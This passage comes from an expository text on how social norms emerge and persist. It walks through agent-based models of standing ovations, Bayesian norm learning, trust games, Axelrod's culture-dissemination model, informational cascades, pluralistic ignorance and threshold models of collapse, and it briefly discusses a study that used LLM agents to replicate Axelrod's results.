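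In this baseline model nobody sits down again, and nobody's propensity ever falls below (1 − σ) × q, so everyone eventually stands. When all agents could see the whole hall, a higher q or a higher σ got everyone standing sooner.

### The view from the front row

The researchers then limited each agent's view to a 30-degree cone in front of it. Agents at the back saw many others but influenced few, while those in the front row saw nobody and influenced many of those behind them. The researchers offer this as a simple model of a social hierarchy.

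At a q of 0.1, the average time until everyone stood rose from 20.25 steps to 59.47. The gap disappeared as q increased. The effect of sensitivity also reversed, with more sensitive audiences now taking longer, especially when σ was above 0.5. Muldoon and colleagues explain that a few influential people can easily stay seated, which keeps those who look to them for guidance seated too.

By the formula, much of the delay comes from the front row. Each person there counts only themselves as visible, so the share they see standing is zero until they stand. Their propensity stays at (1 − σ) × q, which falls as their sensitivity, σ, rises. When q is 0.1, the slowest of the 33 people in that row takes about 57 steps on average to stand if σ is 0.3, 80 if it is 0.5 and 135 if it is 0.7. The first figure is already close to the reported 59.47.

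So a conformist group changes slowly when the people everyone watches have nobody to follow. This holds only if the leaders are as conformist as their followers, and they may not be. If the front row ignored everybody else, its slowest member would need only about 39 steps to change.

### Stubbornness, contagion and late converts

The baseline model can't produce a half-hearted ovation, although real audiences do. The second model therefore multiplies the whole propensity by e^(−αn), where n is the number of rounds so far and α measures inertia. People become less likely to change what they are doing as the rounds pass, and some may never stand up. If α is 0.1, the propensity drops to 37 per cent of its original value after ten rounds and 5 per cent after thirty.

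This model also applies an exponent, β, to the share of the audience that is standing, and β controls how contagious standing is. If 4 per cent are standing, a β of 0.5 gives them as much influence on the others as 20 per cent would have in the baseline model, while a β of 2 gives them almost none. A small β suits a minor change, such as wearing a scarf, which people may copy from a handful of others, and a large β suits a more drastic one.

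In the simulations, the final size of the ovation fell roughly exponentially as inertia increased. It also fell as β rose, because a large crowd can't form unless a small one attracts others. Limiting the agents' sight made little difference to these results.

In the third model, an agent's sensitivity to the others stays near zero until the share standing reaches 1 − q, and then jumps to 1. An agent with a q of 0.1 ignores the others until 90 per cent of them are standing, while an enthusiast with a q of 0.8 joins in at 20 per cent. The idea is that people who dislike a behaviour need to see more of it before they expect it to become widespread. The ovation was complete sooner when q was higher.

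The reported simulations gave all agents the same q, which leaves conformity with little effect. At a q of 0.1, 90 per cent of the audience is standing after about 22 rounds, nearly all of them by their own inclination. Only the last tenth stand because others are standing. By the researchers' own distinction, most of that ovation is a behavioural regularity, meaning that people do the same thing because each of them happens to want to. A mixed audience could behave quite differently, since enthusiasts might prompt the lukewarm to stand, who might then prompt the reluctant. The researchers did try mixed populations, but found no differences they thought worth reporting.

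### Two camps

In all three models so far, sitting is the starting point and standing is the novelty. Many norms have no such starting point. Europeans keep the fork in the left hand throughout a meal, while Americans move it to the right hand to eat, and neither method is obviously the original one.

For such cases Muldoon and colleagues built a symmetric model. Half of the agents prefer one action and half prefer the other. Each agent starts with a random action and can switch back and forth. The inclination q now measures how strongly agents favour their own type's action, with 0.5 meaning indifference. The population can end up in one of three conditions:

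| Outcome | What agents do | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive norm | All choose the same action, half of them against their own preference | Rare |
| Behavioural regularity | Each type chooses its preferred action | More common |
| Mixture | Some agents of a type follow their preference and others don't | Most common |

Norms were most likely to arise when agents were nearly indifferent and highly sensitive to one another, while regularities were most likely when preferences were strong. The researchers consider this realistic, since far more norms are possible than actually exist. They also conclude that the content of norms has little to do with whether one becomes established, or which one does. On this account, people who come to value their way of holding a fork do so because they are used to it.

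Unanimity among 1,089 agents is a strict test, however. Bicchieri's definition requires only that enough others follow the rule, so a population in which 95 per cent hold their forks the same way could well have a norm, yet in the model it counts as a mixture. The formula also makes perfect agreement hard to maintain. Suppose σ is 0.9, everyone is indifferent, and all agents currently choose the same action. The propensity to choose the other one is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If agents made a new random choice with this probability in every round, about 54 of them would deviate in the next. The rarity of full norms therefore reflects the strict definition of "full" as much as how often people come to share a custom.

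### Looking for a rule and creating one

In the ovation models, people give weight to what others do, but the models don't explain why anyone should when the options are equally good. Muldoon, Lisciandra and Hartmann, three of the five authors, took up this question in a second set of simulations, in *Why are there descriptive norms?* (2014). They proposed that people look for regularities everywhere because this helps them deal with nature, and that they carry the habit into social life.

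Their agents consider the hypothesis that a certain behaviour is a norm in their group. They revise its probability by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. The model has three parameters:

- *Initial belief (q):* the probability that an agent gives the hypothesis before seeing anyone act.
- *Expected compliance (c):* the probability that another person follows the behaviour if it is a norm, and equally that the person does not follow it if it isn't.
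- *Epistemic sensitivity (s):* how readily the agent acts on its belief. It adopts the behaviour when its probability for the norm exceeds 1 − s.

The updating is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (c / (1 − c))^(followers seen − non-followers seen)

An agent with an initial belief of 0.4 and a c of 0.7 raises its belief to 0.61 if it sees three others follow the behaviour and two not, and to 0.89 if it sees four follow it and one not. With an s of 0.3, it needs a belief above 0.7 to join in, so it would do so only in the second case. Agents repeat this every round, and they can drop the behaviour if their belief falls.

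The simulated group again had 1,089 members on a grid, each of which could see only the members in a cone ahead of it. A norm became established when the initial belief was high and the other two parameters were at least moderate. No norm emerged when sensitivity was low, because agents did not act on their beliefs.

Norms emerged less easily when agents expected others to follow norms very reliably, because a single person doing something else then counts heavily against the hypothesis that a norm exists. Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.7 sees one more non-follower than followers. If expected compliance (c) is 0.6, the belief falls to 0.61, but if c is 0.9, it falls to 0.21. People who expect others to be sloppy will overlook exceptions and may see a pattern in random behavior.

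Unlike a theory about the moon, a belief in a social norm changes the evidence for it. The paper's title page includes the line "In our search for rules, we create them." An agent that comes to believe in a norm starts following it, and its behavior becomes evidence of the norm for the agents that come after it.

The agents also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose Alice adopts the behaviour, Bob copies her, and Carol sees them both and assumes they decided independently. With a c of 0.7 and an initial belief of 0.3, two independent followers would justify a belief of 0.7. But because Bob copied Alice, Carol has seen only one piece of evidence, which justifies 0.5. She also treats later rounds as new evidence, so watching Alice alone for three rounds would raise her belief to 0.84. The first few people to adopt a behaviour therefore have much more influence than the agents realise.

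Muldoon and colleagues argue that this mistake is natural. People usually believe that those around them make up their own minds, and followers of a fashion like to think they were among the first. This is plausible, but the result still comes from a specific error in otherwise careful reasoning. An agent that understood how much its neighbours copied one another would give less weight to their behaviour, which would weaken the feedback.

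Domain-general reasoning may explain why people notice customs, but the model only assumes that they conform to them. Believing that a custom exists gives nobody a reason to adopt it, so the researchers add a tendency to imitate, for which they cite experiments with children as young as two. The agents must also start with some suspicion that a rule exists, because no norm arises when their initial beliefs are very low.

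### Trust among people who can cheat

Norms of honesty and cooperation are harder to explain than a norm about how to hold a fork, because people have to give something up to follow them. In *Trust Among Strangers* (2004), Bicchieri, Duffy and Tolle simulated such a case with a trust game.

The sender has 1 point and can keep it or entrust it to the receiver. An entrusted point becomes 3, and the receiver can then keep all 3 or split them equally, for 1.5 each. Each player is equally likely to have either role. In a single round, a self-interested receiver keeps everything, so a sender who foresees this keeps the point, and both miss out on the gain.

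When players could only trust or not trust, and reciprocate or not, trust disappeared within about ten generations from a population that started evenly split among the four combinations. About 12 per cent of the players were still willing to reciprocate, but only because nobody trusted them, so their willingness never lowered their payoffs.

The researchers then let each pair play several rounds, and added strategies that respond to the partner's behaviour. Senders could choose from four:

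- *Always trust.*
- *Never trust.*
- *Grim:* trust until cheated, then never again.
- *Hopeful:* after being cheated, withhold trust for one round and then try once more. A second betrayal in a row ends it for good.

Receivers could always reciprocate, never reciprocate, play their own version of grim, which reciprocates until the sender withholds trust, or play *selfish*, which cheats until the sender first withholds trust and is honest from then on. Senders also had four strategies, so there were 16 combinations. After each game of r rounds, a combination's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to how its score compared with the average.

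The receiver's total over the whole game shows why repetition matters:

| Type of sender | Receiver always reciprocates | Receiver never reciprocates |
|---|---|---|
| Always trusts | 1.5r | 3r |
| Grim | 1.5r | 3 |
| Hopeful | 1.5r | 3 if r is 1 or 2, otherwise 6 |
| Never trusts | 0 | 0 |

Against a grim sender, a receiver who cheats earns 3 points once. Honesty earns 1.5 points per round, so it matches cheating after two rounds and earns more from the third. The simulation's outcome changed at the same point. Starting from equal shares of all 16 combinations, trust failed in games of one or two rounds. In games of three rounds, grim senders who reciprocated as receivers took over. In longer games, after 1,000 repetitions, about 60 per cent of the players were hopeful senders, 30 per cent were grim and 10 per cent always trusted, and all of them reciprocated.

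Unlike Axelrod's game, this one doesn't require players to punish bystanders. A sender who stops trusting a cheat keeps 1 point instead of getting nothing, so retaliating benefits the sender and second-order free-riding doesn't arise. Norms between two partners have this advantage because either partner can walk away. The advantage doesn't carry over to the shared kitchen, where nobody can withhold cleanliness from one flatmate alone.

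Bicchieri and colleagues stress that no single strategy is the norm. Once everyone reciprocates, grim, hopeful and unconditionally trusting players all behave and score alike. The unconditional trusters survive because most of the others would retaliate against cheats, which keeps cheats from spreading. An observer who saw only the players' behavior might wrongly conclude that they all follow a simple rule to trust no matter what.

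The starting population matters more than this result suggests. When players who neither trusted nor reciprocated were initially the most common, trust developed only in games of ten rounds. When 85 per cent of the players started as unconditional cooperators, selfish receivers prospered by exploiting them, and in long games came to make up about 60 per cent of the population. Every player in that final population was a hopeful sender, and against hopeful senders a selfish receiver earns 1.5r, the same as an honest one. Most first acts of trust there would end in betrayal, and players would deal honestly only from the third round on.

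In a second version, the researchers added random changes to the population after every game. In long games, the population then settled into much the same mix whatever its starting point, with about 40 per cent hopeful senders who reciprocated and about 1 per cent complete non-cooperators. But the random changes were fairly large, supplying roughly 11 per cent of each new population at the setting used, so they kept adding retaliators even where selection had nearly removed them.

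The "strangers" of the title know nothing about each other's past when they first meet, but they must deal with each other at least three times for trust to take hold. So the model doesn't explain why a traveller who will never return leaves a tip.

### A rule carried out of the small group

Bicchieri addressed the traveller's case separately from these simulations. In *Norms of Cooperation*, Bicchieri (1990) argued that a norm can emerge through learning in a small group and then reach a large population by some other mechanism. A population's size need not be an obstacle. For example, if white families leave a neighbourhood because they expect others to leave, each departure gives the remaining families more reason to go. But larger numbers weaken the incentive to cooperate, because a single defector is harder to notice and punish.

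Two people who meet repeatedly have much better prospects of cooperating. In one of Bicchieri's examples, two players face 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each can always defect or play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. She calculated that a player should choose tit for tat if there is at least a 4.7 per cent chance that the other has done so. If those are the only two strategies, her payoffs give an even lower threshold of about 0.5 per cent. Cooperation can therefore start even when players have little confidence in each other, provided that they lose little by trying it.

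According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Bicchieri's work, people who have learned to cooperate in this way keep cooperating by default when they meet outsiders. They stop only if cooperating clearly does them much more harm than good. Keeping a rule that has served them well saves them the effort of working out a new strategy for each encounter. This would explain why people are honest even when honesty puts them at a disadvantage. The entry cites a 1936 finding by Muzafer Sherif that a norm formed in a group continues to guide its members when they are away from the group.

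The payoffs of the trust game give some idea of when such a default could last. Suppose a receiver meets some senders from a close-knit group, who play grim for ten rounds, and some trusting outsiders, who play a single round. A receiver who cheats everyone gets 3 points per encounter, while one who is honest with everyone gets 15 from each insider and 1.5 from each outsider. Honesty therefore earns more on average if more than one encounter in nine is with an insider.

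But a third kind of person, honest at home and dishonest abroad, does better than either. General honesty therefore survives as a default only if people can't easily tell the two situations apart, or if checking takes more effort than it's worth. This fits Bicchieri's emphasis on saving effort, and suggests that the norm would be weakest where outsiders are easy to recognise.

### Approval is missing

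The agents in the ovation models respond to what others do, and have no beliefs about what others think they ought to do. Lisciandra (2013), in *The Emergence of Norms in Society*, deliberately limits both the ovation models and the Bayesian one to a single level of expectations, and leaves norms that rest on further levels to later work. Even the empirical expectations are rudimentary in the ovation models, where agents react to the share of the audience now standing and don't forecast what others will do.

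The trust model has conditional strategies, but their condition differs from the one in Bicchieri's definition. A grim sender's choice depends on whether this partner has cheated, not on whether most people are honest or would disapprove of cheating. Bicchieri and her co-authors state that they are modelling how a pattern of behaviour emerges, not how expectations do.

These simulations leave out normative expectations, which limits what they can explain. They show how a custom might spread when the options are equally good, and how cooperation might last when partners can retaliate. Neither result explains how holding a fork in the wrong hand comes to count as bad manners. Muldoon and colleagues acknowledge that a descriptive norm may gain normative force over time, but their model has no step where this happens.

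A custom might become a social norm once enough people take its popularity as a sign that others approve of it. The dictators in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment may have inferred approval from conduct in this way. To test this, a simulation would need agents whose beliefs about what others approve of can differ both from what they see others do and from what others actually think.

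## How traits spread between neighbours: Axelrod's culture model

The ovation models follow one custom at a time, but people who share a way of greeting often share a language and a style of dress too. Axelrod built another simulation around this fact. In *The Dissemination of Culture*, an article in *The Complexity of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1997), he asked why people remain different if they become more alike whenever they interact. He used "culture" to mean everything people influence one another on, including social norms.

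### One interaction by hand

The model consists of sites on a square grid, which one can think of as villages. Each site has several features, such as language or dress, and each feature takes one of several traits. With five features and ten traits per feature, a five-digit number describes a site's culture. Every site starts with random traits and deals only with its neighbours to the north, east, south and west. The program then repeats two steps:

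1. It picks a random site and one of that site's neighbours.
2. With a probability equal to the share of features on which the two agree, the site copies the neighbour's trait on one feature where they differ.

In Axelrod's example, a site with culture 82330 meets its southern neighbour, 67730. Their last two digits match, so there is a 40 per cent chance that they interact. If they do, and the first digit is chosen at random, the site copies its neighbour's 6 and becomes 62330, and their similarity rises to 60 per cent.

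This step also leaves the site with nothing in common with its western neighbour, 87254. The two had agreed only on the first digit, so they can no longer interact unless another neighbour changes one of them. If the site had copied the second digit instead, it would have become 87330, and its similarity to the western neighbour would have doubled to 40 per cent. Copying always makes a site more similar to the neighbour it copies, but can make it less similar to its other neighbours.

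Change stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. A mathematical note, *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, proves that every run eventually freezes like this, and that the starting traits affect which frozen state it reaches.

### How many cultures survive

Axelrod counted the regions left at the end, where a region is a connected block of sites with the same culture. The table gives his averages over ten runs on a 10 by 10 grid. The figures in brackets are the chance that two neighbours start out agreeing on at least one feature. For F features with q traits each, this chance is 1 − (1 − 1/q)ᶠ.

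| Features | 5 traits each | 10 traits each | 15 traits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 (67%) | 3.2 (41%) | 20.0 (29%) |
| 10 | 1.0 (89%) | 1.0 (65%) | 1.4 (50%) |
| 15 | 1.0 (96%) | 1.0 (79%) | 1.2 (64%) |

More traits per feature leave more regions, because neighbours are less likely to match. More features leave fewer regions, even though they also make cultures more complex, because neighbours have more chances to match on at least one feature, and a single match is enough for copying to begin. Longer-range contact also reduces diversity. Averaged over all nine combinations of feature and trait counts, 3.4 regions survived when sites had four neighbours, and 1.5 when they had twelve.

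So local convergence can leave lasting differences, which was Axelrod's main point. But the number of regions overstates the surviving diversity. One run with five features and ten traits froze after about 81,000 events with three regions, the largest of which covered 95 of the 100 sites.

### Why large territories end up more uniform

Axelrod varied the size of the grid while keeping five features and fifteen traits, and the result was so odd that he first suspected a programming error. To check it, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues rebuilt the model inside Sugarscape, a separate simulation program (*Aligning Simulation Models*, 1996).

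| Grid | Regions, Axelrod's program | Regions, Sugarscape |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | | 9.8 |
| 10 × 10 | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| 12 × 12 | about 23 | |
| 20 × 20 | 16.3 | 14.8 |
| 50 × 50 | about 6 | |
| 100 × 100 | about 2 | |

Their first attempt gave only 9.2 regions on the 20 by 20 grid. In Sugarscape, every site acted once before any acted again, while Axelrod's program picked a site at random each time. Once they removed this seemingly trivial difference, the results agreed.

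Small grids have no room for many regions, but the decline in regions on large grids is harder to explain. Axelrod began with a row of six sites, four with culture 11111 and two with 11112. Only the two sites at the boundary can change, and each is equally likely to copy the other, so the boundary moves at random until it reaches one end. Because it starts closer to the minority's end, the majority culture wins about 70 per cent of the time, even though the model has no built-in bias towards the majority.

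In this way similar cultures absorb one another. Boundaries between neighbours with nothing in common last longer, but they can also dissolve if a trait spreading through one region happens to match a trait on the other side. This happens more often the longer a run continues, and large grids take much longer to freeze. A 32 by 32 grid takes about 10,000 events per site to freeze, and a 100 by 100 grid takes just over 100,000. One run on a 100 by 100 grid ended with two regions, one of them a single site.

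The little evidence Axelrod found on real territories contradicts this pattern. In the Solomon Islands, islands of less than 100 square miles had one language each, and larger ones had roughly one more for every additional 190 square miles. He noted that languages also diverge on large islands and that their environments are more varied, both of which the model leaves out.

This pattern holds only for some settings of the model. In *Culture-area relation in Axelrod's model for culture dissemination*, Barbosa and Fontanari (2009) ran each setting at least 1,000 times and counted the distinct cultures. With three features, the number of cultures eventually fell as area grew, but only if each feature had fewer than 16 traits. With 16 or more, it kept rising towards the maximum possible, and with two features it never fell, however many traits there were.

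### A sharp threshold

The dividing line at 16 traits is an example of a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's overall state, like water freezing. Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani (2000), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for social influence*, had found this kind of transition by measuring the share of the grid that the largest region covers. With ten features, that region covered almost the whole grid when there were fewer than about 300 traits, and a negligible share when there were more. The drop was steeper on larger grids. With only two features, the largest region's share fell gradually to zero as the number of traits approached the critical value.

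The figure of 300 depends on how they assigned the starting traits. They used a Poisson distribution, which bunches values around its average, so two sites matched about as often as they would with 60 equally likely traits. In later simulations with equally likely traits, as in Axelrod's version, the threshold was near 50.

Castellano and colleagues also found that runs below the threshold take longer to freeze as the number of sites grows, while above it the freezing time does not depend on the size of the grid. A large territory becomes uniform only if its size gives traits more time to travel, so Axelrod's surprising result does not hold above the threshold.

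The 20 regions in Axelrod's table survived because the grid was small. Five features with fifteen traits each put the model below the threshold, so in a large population with the same numbers of features and traits, nearly everybody would end up with one culture.

### What a little random change does

Above the threshold, diversity still seems secure because neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. However, the model leaves out what Axelrod called cultural drift, in which people sometimes change a habit for no particular reason. A journal reviewer asked him to add it, but he found the results too complicated to describe coherently and left the problem to others.

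Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003), in *Global culture*, let the model freeze, changed one random trait at one site, let it freeze again, and repeated the cycle. They used a 100 by 100 grid with ten features and 60 traits, above the threshold. The largest region occasionally shrank but mostly grew, until a single culture covered the grid.

The reason is easiest to see for sites in a row. A site that copies a trait gains one shared feature with the neighbour it copied and loses at most one with its other neighbour, so copying never reduces the total number of features shared, summed over all pairs of neighbours. In a frozen mixture of cultures, copying has stopped with this total below its maximum. A random change can give two unlike neighbours something in common, after which copying resumes and may raise the total. Only when all sites have the same culture can the total rise no further.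 On a grid, a site that copies one neighbour can lose agreement with up to three others, so this proof fails, and the researchers relied on simulations.

They then let random changes happen continually, without waiting for the model to freeze. What matters now is whether the population can absorb one change before the next arrives. They estimated that this takes about N × ln N events in a population of N sites, which gives a rough limit on how often sites can change at random if one culture is to dominate:

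| Population | Random changes must be rarer than about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 460 events |
| 10,000 | 1 in 92,000 events |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 14 million events |

If changes are rarer than this, the population spends long periods in one shared culture and occasionally moves to another. If changes are more frequent, many cultures coexist but keep shifting. In very large populations, even extremely rare changes are enough to maintain diversity.

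Axelrod was right that copying between neighbours need not make everyone alike, but the permanent differences he described occur only if people with nothing in common have no influence at all on each other and nobody ever changes a trait spontaneously. Axtell and colleagues remarked in 1996 that any exception to either condition would eventually lead to a single culture. That is true of small populations with rare changes, but not of large ones.

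With random change, the similarity rule, Axelrod's main innovation, also loses most of its importance. When Klemm and colleagues let sites copy any neighbour, however different, the size of the largest region still depended on random change and population size in the same way. The number of traits, which is decisive without random change, also hardly mattered.

When the researchers instead replaced all of a site's traits at once, as if a stranger had moved in, diversity survived if the number of traits was above a threshold. Frozen differences can therefore withstand the arrival of complete outsiders better than small innovations by existing members, presumably because an outsider rarely has anything in common with either side of a boundary.

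*Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011) combines Axelrod's similarity rule with social influence, in which several neighbours affect a site together, to make cultural differences last. Diversity was much more robust than in Axelrod's model. A lone innovator has little effect if others respond to what their neighbours do collectively, and the paper concludes that cultural groups may preserve global diversity by discouraging experimentation. This makes it closer to a model of norms, since groups often discourage experimentation by disapproving of it.

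### A version with language models

In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that LLM agents reproduce Axelrod's result. They placed 100 agents on a 10 by 10 grid and gave each agent five features, its tastes in music, food, fashion, politics and leisure, with five options per feature. More similar neighbours were more likely to interact, and a language model decided how an agent responded. Over 100 rounds, the share of neighbouring pairs that agreed on at least three features rose from 12 to 50 per cent. About 65 different cultures remained.

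The first finding is reasonable evidence of local convergence. The second does not match Axelrod's, because all ten of his runs with five features and five options per feature ended in a single region. The remaining cultures may have survived only because the experiment stopped too early. If each agent acted once per round, 100 rounds amount to 10,000 events, and Axelrod's sample run needed eight times as many. Alternatively, the agents may have tended to keep their assigned tastes, which is not a mechanism in Axelrod's model. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the same simulation software, used the same grid, features, options and number of rounds, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would run until the agents stopped changing and would include fifteen options per feature, where Axelrod's model does leave many regions.

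### Which groups share a norm

The culture model explains which people come to share a norm. People adopt norms from those they already resemble, so norms spread together with languages, tastes and beliefs. If everyone in a region greets with two kisses and eats late, the two customs may be unrelated and may simply have spread through the same contacts.

In the row of six sites, no one gains anything by matching the majority, but the minority custom usually disappears because it has fewer followers to lose. So when a convention replaces a minority custom, that alone doesn't show that people gained something by matching the majority.

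The model leaves out most of what the other accounts use to explain compliance. "No one makes choices," one of Axelrod's reviewers objected. It has no payoffs, so a habit of returning lost wallets spreads as easily as a habit of keeping them. Unlike in the norms game, nobody punishes anyone, and the only consequence for a site that abandons a custom is a change in which neighbours it can influence.

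Sites also have no expectations. They copy one neighbour's trait regardless of how many others share it or whether anyone approves, so the model cannot distinguish a social norm from a habit that spreads by copying. A site also cannot privately reject what it does, so the model cannot represent someone like Hamilton, who duelled despite objecting to the practice.

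## Unpopular norms, tipping points and sudden collapse

A norm can survive even when most members of a group privately reject it, as Hamilton rejected duelling.

Bicchieri reports a study of American prison guards in which 78 per cent approved of an officer defending an accused inmate at a disciplinary hearing. Only 44 per cent of those guards thought their colleagues would agree. Surveys of white Americans in the 1960s and 1970s found a similar error. Just 18 per cent favoured racial segregation, but 47 per cent believed most white people did.

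Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others support it. According to Bicchieri, it arises when people look to one another for guidance, cannot speak openly, and take others' behavior as a sign of their beliefs. A guard, for example, knows that his own toughness is partly for show but assumes that his colleagues' is sincere.

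One explanation for this error is that fear of embarrassment is hard to see in other people. Bicchieri adds that the fear itself depends on the error, because people dread punishment only if they think the others sincerely support the norm. A guard who knew that the other guards acted tough out of the same fear would have little reason to be afraid.

Harmful norms often last even though people don't mistake them for good ones, as Bicchieri and Fukui pointed out in *The Great Illusion* (1999). Pluralistic ignorance helps to explain why, since noticing the harm is not enough to end a norm if everybody thinks they are alone in noticing it. This helps to answer an old argument that harmful norms cannot last, because people would notice the harm and change their ways.

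### A cascade, step by step

Bicchieri and Fukui explained how such a norm could start with an informational cascade, in which people copy those who acted before them and ignore what they themselves know or want. In the version in Bicchieri's book, people choose between two options, such as beer and soda. They know how large the majority is but not which drink it prefers.

A few of them are *trendsetters*, who like to express their own taste and therefore order first. The rest are *conformists*, who wait and then order whatever they think the majority prefers. Conformists assume that the people they observe are ordering according to their own taste.

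Suppose that 90 out of 100 guests at a party would rather drink soda, and that two of the guests are trendsetters.

1. Both trendsetters happen to like beer, and order it.
2. A conformist who prefers soda now has three pieces of evidence, namely two beers and their own taste. Each beer makes it nine times as likely that beer is the majority's drink, and their own taste makes it nine times less likely. The odds are therefore 9 to 1 in favour of beer.
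3. The conformist orders beer, and so does every other conformist, since they all reason from the same two orders.
4. All 100 guests are drinking beer, although 90 of them would have preferred soda.

If the trendsetters had ordered one beer and one soda, the orders would have cancelled out and all the guests would have followed their own taste. An unpopular norm therefore requires a misleading start. If the trendsetters are a random sample of the population, its probability is as follows:

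| Share of people who prefer soda | 2 trendsetters | 10 trendsetters | 20 trendsetters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | <1% | <1% |
| 80% | 4% | 1% | <1% |
| 70% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 60% | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| 55% | 20% | 26% | 25% |

The model easily produces norms that a narrow majority dislikes, but rarely ones that nearly everyone dislikes. Such widely disliked norms are more likely if the people who act first are atypical of the population. Bicchieri cites Tocqueville's account of eighteenth-century France, where believers kept quiet because a loud minority hostile to the Church seemed to speak for the nation.

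The conformists' desire to fit in also matters, because it is so strong that they follow a majority of 51 per cent as readily as one of 99 per cent. In *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* (Neill, 2005), people weigh their own taste against the size of the majority they perceive. Typically only some of them then follow the herd, but most can still end up choosing the option they like less, even when the pressure to conform is fairly low.

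### How fragile is the result?

Bicchieri argues that such a norm can collapse as easily as it arose. Suppose a few guests order soda by mistake, and the others think there is a 5 per cent chance that any such order is a mistake. After one soda, a guest who prefers soda still puts the odds at about 1.5 to 1 that beer is the majority's drink. After two, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of soda. Those who like soda now switch, while those who like beer keep drinking it. In general, the number of visible deviations needed to end the norm equals the trendsetters' lead that started it.

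This calculation relies on two assumptions, one of which is that people rarely dismiss deviations as mistakes. With a 90 per cent majority, two soda orders are no longer enough if guests think that more than about 19 per cent of such orders are mistakes.

The other is that guests count only the trendsetters' two beers as evidence and ignore the 98 that followed. This fits poorly with pluralistic ignorance, in which people take everyone's behaviour as sincere, because a guest would then count all 100 beers and two sodas would hardly matter. A credible opinion poll avoids this difficulty because it reveals many people's preferences at once.

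People who dislike a norm may also help to enforce it. Someone who fears being caught only pretending to support the norm can show loyalty by punishing others, an idea Bicchieri takes from the economist Timur Kuran. People who secretly agree with the first deviators then punish them, and everyone else concludes that support for the norm is real. However, Merdes, whose network model is described below, found no evidence of such false enforcement in the surveys and experiments he reviewed.

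In *'Everybody's doing it'*, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2025) found experimentally that uncertainty about what others wanted played a crucial part in sustaining a bad norm. They were testing whether bad norms depend on this uncertainty, since a norm might persist even among people who know one another's preferences if nobody wants to be the only one to change.

### A misleading start on a network

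In the party example, everyone can see the trendsetters. Merdes (2017), in *Growing Unpopular Norms*, instead simulated a growing network in which people see only their own contacts and nobody has a special desire to go first. He wanted to reproduce the results of a survey on heavy drinking, in which students' private attitudes were spread fairly evenly over the scale but their estimates of other students' attitudes clustered around a higher point.

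Each agent has a private preference from 1 to 11, drawn at random. The first 40 agents act on their preferences. Each newcomer links to ten existing agents, favouring those who already have many links, and adopts the median of its own preference and its contacts' behaviour. It never changes its behaviour afterwards.

In one run with 1,000 agents, behaviour clustered tightly around a level 0.73 points away from the average preference because the first agents were unrepresentative. The average of 40 random preferences typically misses the true average of 6 by about half a point, and later arrivals copy the error. As more agents joined, the average preference moved towards 6, but the norm followed much more slowly.

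The early agents tend to become the network's hubs. Across many runs, the preferences of the best-connected 5 per cent of agents accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in the norm, compared with 8 per cent for the average preference of the whole population.

Having more contacts did not necessarily help. Newcomers got more information but gave less weight to their own preferences, which were the only new evidence entering the system. Merdes also added a single source that everyone could see, such as a national broadcaster. Although it was only one of a newcomer's eleven contacts, it shifted the norm noticeably because it had already influenced the other ten.

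The model shows that early arrivals who remain visible are enough to produce pluralistic ignorance, even without unusual personalities. However, the gap of 0.73 is modest and comes from a run that Merdes chose as an illustration. Because agents never revise their behaviour, the model also cannot show how an unpopular norm ends.

### One person's threshold

A group can also fail to change even when everyone knows that the others want it to. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that the outcome can then depend on a single person.

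Imagine 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each level. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Those two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

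If the second person's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer might conclude that one crowd was violent and the other contained one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people had the same thresholds in both.

The position of the gap determines the outcome. Raising the threshold of 50 to 51 would have stopped the riot at 50 people. Predicting whether a norm will collapse therefore requires knowing how thresholds are distributed, since a survey of average feelings could miss a decisive gap.

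Researchers have begun to measure individual thresholds, meaning how much support for an option each person needs to see before switching to it. AlphaGalileo's *Why Some People Change Only When Enough Others Do* describes survey experiments in which people repeatedly chose between energy policies or messaging apps while seeing different levels of support for each. The researchers estimated each person's threshold from these choices. Such estimates could make Bicchieri's theory easier to test.

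### Who moves first

Granovetter's example assumes there is a person with threshold 0. Bicchieri and Funcke (2018), in *Norm Change*, asked what makes someone willing to be the first to abandon an established norm. They also call such people trendsetters, but the trendsetters in the party example are different, because they choose first when there is no norm yet and obey the norm once it exists.

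Breaking an established norm is risky because others may disapprove or retaliate. The people most likely to do it care little about the norm and see little risk in breaking it. A person can have one of these characteristics without the other. A sceptic, for example, may still obey a norm in public because the neighbours are watching. According to Andrighetto and Vriens, first movers also tend to believe strongly in the alternative and to make up their own minds.

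The effect of trendsetters depends on who sees them. In Bicchieri and Funcke's definition, expectations concern a person's *reference network*, the people whose behaviour and approval matter to them. Suppose everyone has ten people in their reference network and will drop a norm once three of them have. Three trendsetters can then win over everyone whose network includes all three, but they will convert no one if they are so scattered that no network includes more than one of them.

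Concentration also has a drawback. If people at the edge of the trendsetters' circle have only one or two contacts inside it, the change stops there. The circle could then abandon the norm without most of society noticing much. In simulations, Bicchieri and Funcke showed that the network around the trendsetters can help or hinder change.

### How corruption can end abruptly

Bicchieri and Carlo Rovelli's 1995 paper *Evolution and Revolution* models how a corrupt system can persist for a long time and then collapse. Evidence from the prosecutions in Italy's "Bribesville" scandal suggested that many who paid or took bribes did not approve of bribery. But a firm that stopped paying could expect to lose future contracts while its competitors kept paying.

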